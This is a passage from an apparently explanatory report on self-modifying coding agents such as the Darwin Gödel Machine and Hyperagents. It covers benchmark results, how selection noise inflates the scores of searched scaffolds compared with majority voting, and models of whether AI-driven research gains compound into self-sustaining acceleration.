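| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

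On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold helped all three models, and the simple scaffold had apparently limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Polyglot, the improvement almost disappeared with the other models, and putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent raised the score further than evolving the agent for 80 rounds with o3-mini did. Some of the gains also transferred between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved there, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

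Many of the changes are sensible engineering, such as showing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another change is to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. This is repeated sampling inside the scaffold and uses more compute per task, so part of the higher score may come from the additional attempts.

Two ablations tested the search. In one, the starting agent wrote every change, so improvements to the agents never helped with later changes. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent and made very little progress on SWE-bench. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, and a search that kept only the best agent would have discarded them. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the final agent still fell short of the best proprietary ones.

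### Later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine

One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the search chooses parents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains that an agent's current benchmark score doesn't always match its potential for further improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, a measure that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls clade-level metaproductivity. For example, it would favour an agent that scores 35 per cent but whose descendants average 42 over one that scores 40 but whose descendants average 35.

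*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of the original system, which assumes that an agent that is better at the benchmark is also better at changing its own code. This is plausible when the benchmark tests programming, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't become a better programmer. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that changes the code in one program, and can edit both.

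They ran each method five times. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' median score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, similar to the original system's gain. On two other tasks, the median test scores were:

| Method | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Designing rewards for training a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifier | 0.000 | 0.213 |
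| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original system, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first column starts at zero because the starting agent's answers weren't in the required format, so the rise overstates the improvement. The advantage over the hand-adapted original system was not statistically significant on either task. The ablations are more informative, since both the editable modifier and the archive made a significant difference.

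*Hyperagents* also tests whether the agents got better at improving agents. The researchers froze a modifier from a finished run and had it make 50 new agents for a task it had never worked on, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then measured how much the best new agent improved on the starting agent. The original modifier produced little or no improvement, while modifiers evolved on paper review and robotics produced significantly better graders. The evolved modifiers had acquired general tools such as a persistent memory and a record of past performance.

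This is direct evidence that one improvement can make later ones easier. But Zhang and colleagues write that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the models, tasks and evaluation stayed fixed. Showing acceleration would require comparing modifiers from several successive stages and finding that the gains per round keep growing.

### When a majority vote does as well

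The experiments with self-modifying agents don't include a comparison with independent drafts of the scaffold. Gideoni and colleagues made that comparison on the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. The scaffolds used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers used each method to search for the scaffold that scored best on the 2024 questions, then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

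ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds, repeated sampling evaluated 50, and ADAS, an earlier system with a fixed modifier, could evaluate up to 90. The comparison also included a scaffold that needs no search. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

All three search methods lost more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, while majority voting lost only about five. On the 2025 questions, majority voting beat every scaffold the searches had chosen. ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling were indistinguishable. In repeated tests of their chosen scaffolds, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of scoring higher than a run of the other.

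The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the five points that voting lost. Selection error can explain much of the rest. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a scaffold's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus noise. The scaffold with the highest measured accuracy tends to have benefited from luck, which doesn't carry over to a new test.

Suppose the true accuracies of 50 scaffolds follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the measurements add noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen scaffold's lead over the average scaffold is therefore

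apparent lead = 2.25 · √(τ² + σ²)

real lead = 2.25 · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 runs of each question to bring the noise down to 0.5 percentage points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the three runs used in the searches leave about 2.2 points. If the scaffolds' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, the formulas give:

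| Runs per question | Noise σ | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 points | 5.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

With three runs, the chosen scaffold looks 4.6 points better than it is. Adding the five points for harder questions brings the total close to the observed drop. The one-point spread is an assumption, but the pattern holds for any spread much smaller than the noise.

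Noisy scores hurt a loop more than they hurt repeated sampling, because the loop also uses scores to choose parents. If most of a parent's lead is luck, its children start from a scaffold little better than average, and the loop uses longer prompts for little benefit.

Running every scaffold 60 times per question would take 20 times as many calls. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend testing all scaffolds with few calls and retesting the best 20 per cent thoroughly, which they estimate takes half as much compute as testing them all thoroughly. They then choose the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run. With this procedure, repeated sampling found a scaffold that was better than any from the original searches and about as good as voting over ten answers, which takes only a few lines of code.

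The Darwin Gödel Machine shows signs of the same error. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. But the SWE-bench gain is too large to be luck. With 200 tasks and a true score of 50 per cent, the standard deviation from noise is 3.5 points, so even the luckiest of 80 equally good agents would score only about nine points above its true score. A scaffold also has more to do when repairing a large project than when answering a competition question, since the agent has to find files, make edits and test them. Voting is hard to apply to these repairs because two correct ones rarely have the same text.

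### Whether the gains compound

A sequence of improvements can continue without speeding up. Repeated speed-ups of the same kernel, for instance, would each save less training time than the one before. For improvement to accelerate on its own, gains must raise the rate of later gains by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and require that it happen without additional researchers or computers. They write the condition as a product of three responses:

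return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1

To estimate them, they measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

- **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
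- **Response of AI ability to better algorithms.** When algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the index rises by about 0.065 points.
- **Response of research effort to AI ability.** Researchers have almost no direct data on this. Given the other two values, the product exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. By the same calculation, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points for the feedback to be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough.

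AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain in training efficiency, for example, adds 0.065 points to the index. Each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, so the gain raises it by about 0.6 per cent. Productivity would have to rise by more than 1 per cent for the cycle to sustain an acceleration.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when one counts all stages of development, not just the initial training. With that figure and no other changes, the product becomes:

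| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The first two rows use the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Only the highest productivity figure combined with the faster progress meets the condition. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

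Even if the condition holds at first, it may later fail. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, which occur when AI speeds up only some parts of development. If two necessary steps each take half the compute and AI reduces one step's compute to zero, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising until the other step improves. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of the processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in running models faster, and less with new architectures, which take compute-intensive training runs to assess. Evolutionary search also works best where checking takes little compute, since it needs an evaluator that can score many candidates.

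Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route:

χa / σ > 1

Here a is how much an increase in AI ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If a is 0.8, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8, and the effects of an improvement fade over successive development cycles. Doubling the research budget makes progress faster but leaves the ratio unchanged in the basic model. A rapid rise in benchmark scores therefore isn't evidence of compounding, which can also begin before any acceleration is visible.

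The ratio can also be higher for the whole field than for any one developer. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Such gains can spread through published search systems and kernels.

Research is probably becoming more responsive to improvements in AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but did not say how large that share had become. The developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending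 between staff, experiments and running models, and how much research productivity changes when staff switch from one model to the next.
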